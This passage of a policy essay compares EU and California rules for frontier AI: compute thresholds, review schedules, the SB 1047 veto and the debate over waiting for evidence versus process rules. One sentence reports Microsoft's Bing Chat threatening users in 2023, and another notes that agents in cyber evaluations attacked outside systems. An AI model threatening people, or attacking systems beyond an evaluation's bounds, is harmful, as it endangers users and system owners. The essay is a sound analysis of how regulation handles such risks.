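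The Act also generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market. According to the text in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, this exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to check that it conforms to the Act. A cyber evaluation probably does not fit this definition, even with live internet access, because it has a different purpose. Most of the 2026 evaluations were also supposed to stay inside a simulation.

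A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has separate duties to evaluate it and report serious incidents. Those duties may well apply to what happens during an evaluation, but they do not require the evaluator to get a plan approved, limit the test's length or obtain anyone's consent. The owners of the systems that the agents attacked would have to rely mainly on computer misuse law and civil liability. The law therefore sets more specific conditions for testing a recruitment tool on volunteers than for testing a model that can break into companies' computer systems.

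### California's annual review

California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, higher than the EU's, and counts later fine-tuning towards it. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed under EU law to pose systemic risk but is below California's threshold. SB 53's most demanding duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

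The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify whether it does. Both criteria favour simple measures such as compute and revenue over capability tests, which can't be run until a model exists.

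California has a schedule for reviewing its threshold, but the department can only advise, and the legislature must pass any change. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects, but it has no set schedule for reviews. A legislature could give an agency the power to amend a threshold and a deadline for either amending it or explaining why it has not.

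California's review is also limited to who the law covers. It does not extend to the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes the $1 billion damage figure that Anterola and colleagues borrowed for their harm model. The department could recommend a different compute threshold every year without anyone having to reconsider that figure.

### The case for waiting for evidence

A year before SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, including the ability to shut a model down. In his veto message, as quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), he called for risk management "rooted in science and fact" and objected to the bill's focus on large models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the public could get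 a false sense of security.

In his message, Newsom explicitly rejected waiting until a disaster had happened. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general objection in their book *AI Snake Oil*. They think it is meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a human's. "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions", they write, and they advise policymakers against acting on such estimates.

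They are right that there is no data on a catastrophe that has never happened. But a decision not to regulate also depends on a view of how likely the harm is, so the lack of data doesn't mean a government should do nothing. Their argument is stronger against costly, permanent rules than against cheap ones that a legislature can later repeal. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors take roughly that position in another article, where they ask for strong evidence before "highly committal policy".

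### The case for making developers produce it

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* replies that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Harms that are hard to measure also get less attention than those that fit a benchmark. And a system can work well for a long time before it fails badly. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Nine successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 28% per flight, at 95% confidence.

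The essay also compares calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation, and points out that five of the Bommasani article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies. Those ties are a good reason to check the article's claims, but they do not show that any of those claims is false.

The essay's more useful contribution is to distinguish substantive from process regulation. Substantive rules restrict what a developer may build or release, while process rules require the developer to register a model, assess its risks, keep records or report incidents. Weak evidence may justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the process rule produces the evidence. If a compute threshold triggers only paperwork, the essay considers the burden of a false alarm negligible.

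For the invented regulator, a process rule makes a false alarm less harmful, so a lower threshold is sensible even when nobody knows how common misses are. The rule's weakness is that a report protects people only once someone acts on it.

### How the two EU deferrals bear on the dispute

The Omnibus gives some support to advocates of waiting. Legislators fixed a start date before the standards existed, and the European Union later found that delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This also weakens the assumption that process rules impose almost no burden, since documentation was among the duties that companies found hard to prepare for without guidance.

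Companies lacked an agreed way to show that they complied, but the recitals do not claim that high-risk systems had turned out to be less dangerous or that their dangers were speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about missing data hardly applies, because recruitment and credit decisions happen in large numbers and leave records. The delay supports the narrower rule that a duty should not begin before the people subject to it can find out how to meet it.

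The reasoning in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* implies that legislators should have kept the original date for simple record-keeping and postponed only the requirements that depended most on technical standards. Instead, they postponed both. The standards may exist by December 2027, but regulators will have sixteen fewer months of compulsory records to judge them by. This does not show that industry engineered the delay, and the official reasons for it are plausible on their own.

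The same legislators moved quickly where harm was already visible. The Omnibus bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider intended that use or failed to take reasonable precautions against it. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, a year before the first high-risk duties. The European Union justified it by citing the widespread use of "nudification" apps. Advocates of waiting could cite the ban as a rule based on observed harm, and their opponents could answer that it came only after many people had become victims.

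The compute threshold fits the advice in *Pitfalls* much better. Legislators did not wait for proof that models above 10²⁵ FLOP were dangerous, and the duties they attached are mostly testing, risk management and reporting. Newsom's objection to thresholds based on size still applies, since a small specialised model can fall below them. But it is weaker here than against a rule based on size alone, because a provider can contest the rule and the Commission can extend it to individual models below the threshold.

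Even so, the threshold produces evidence mainly about the models above it. If all the compulsory evaluations and incident reports come from those models, the Commission may find harmless ones that give it a reason to raise the threshold, but it will learn much less about harmful models below the threshold that would give it a reason to lower it. To get evidence on both kinds of error, the Commission would also need the same evaluations from a sample of models trained with somewhat less than 10²⁵ FLOP.
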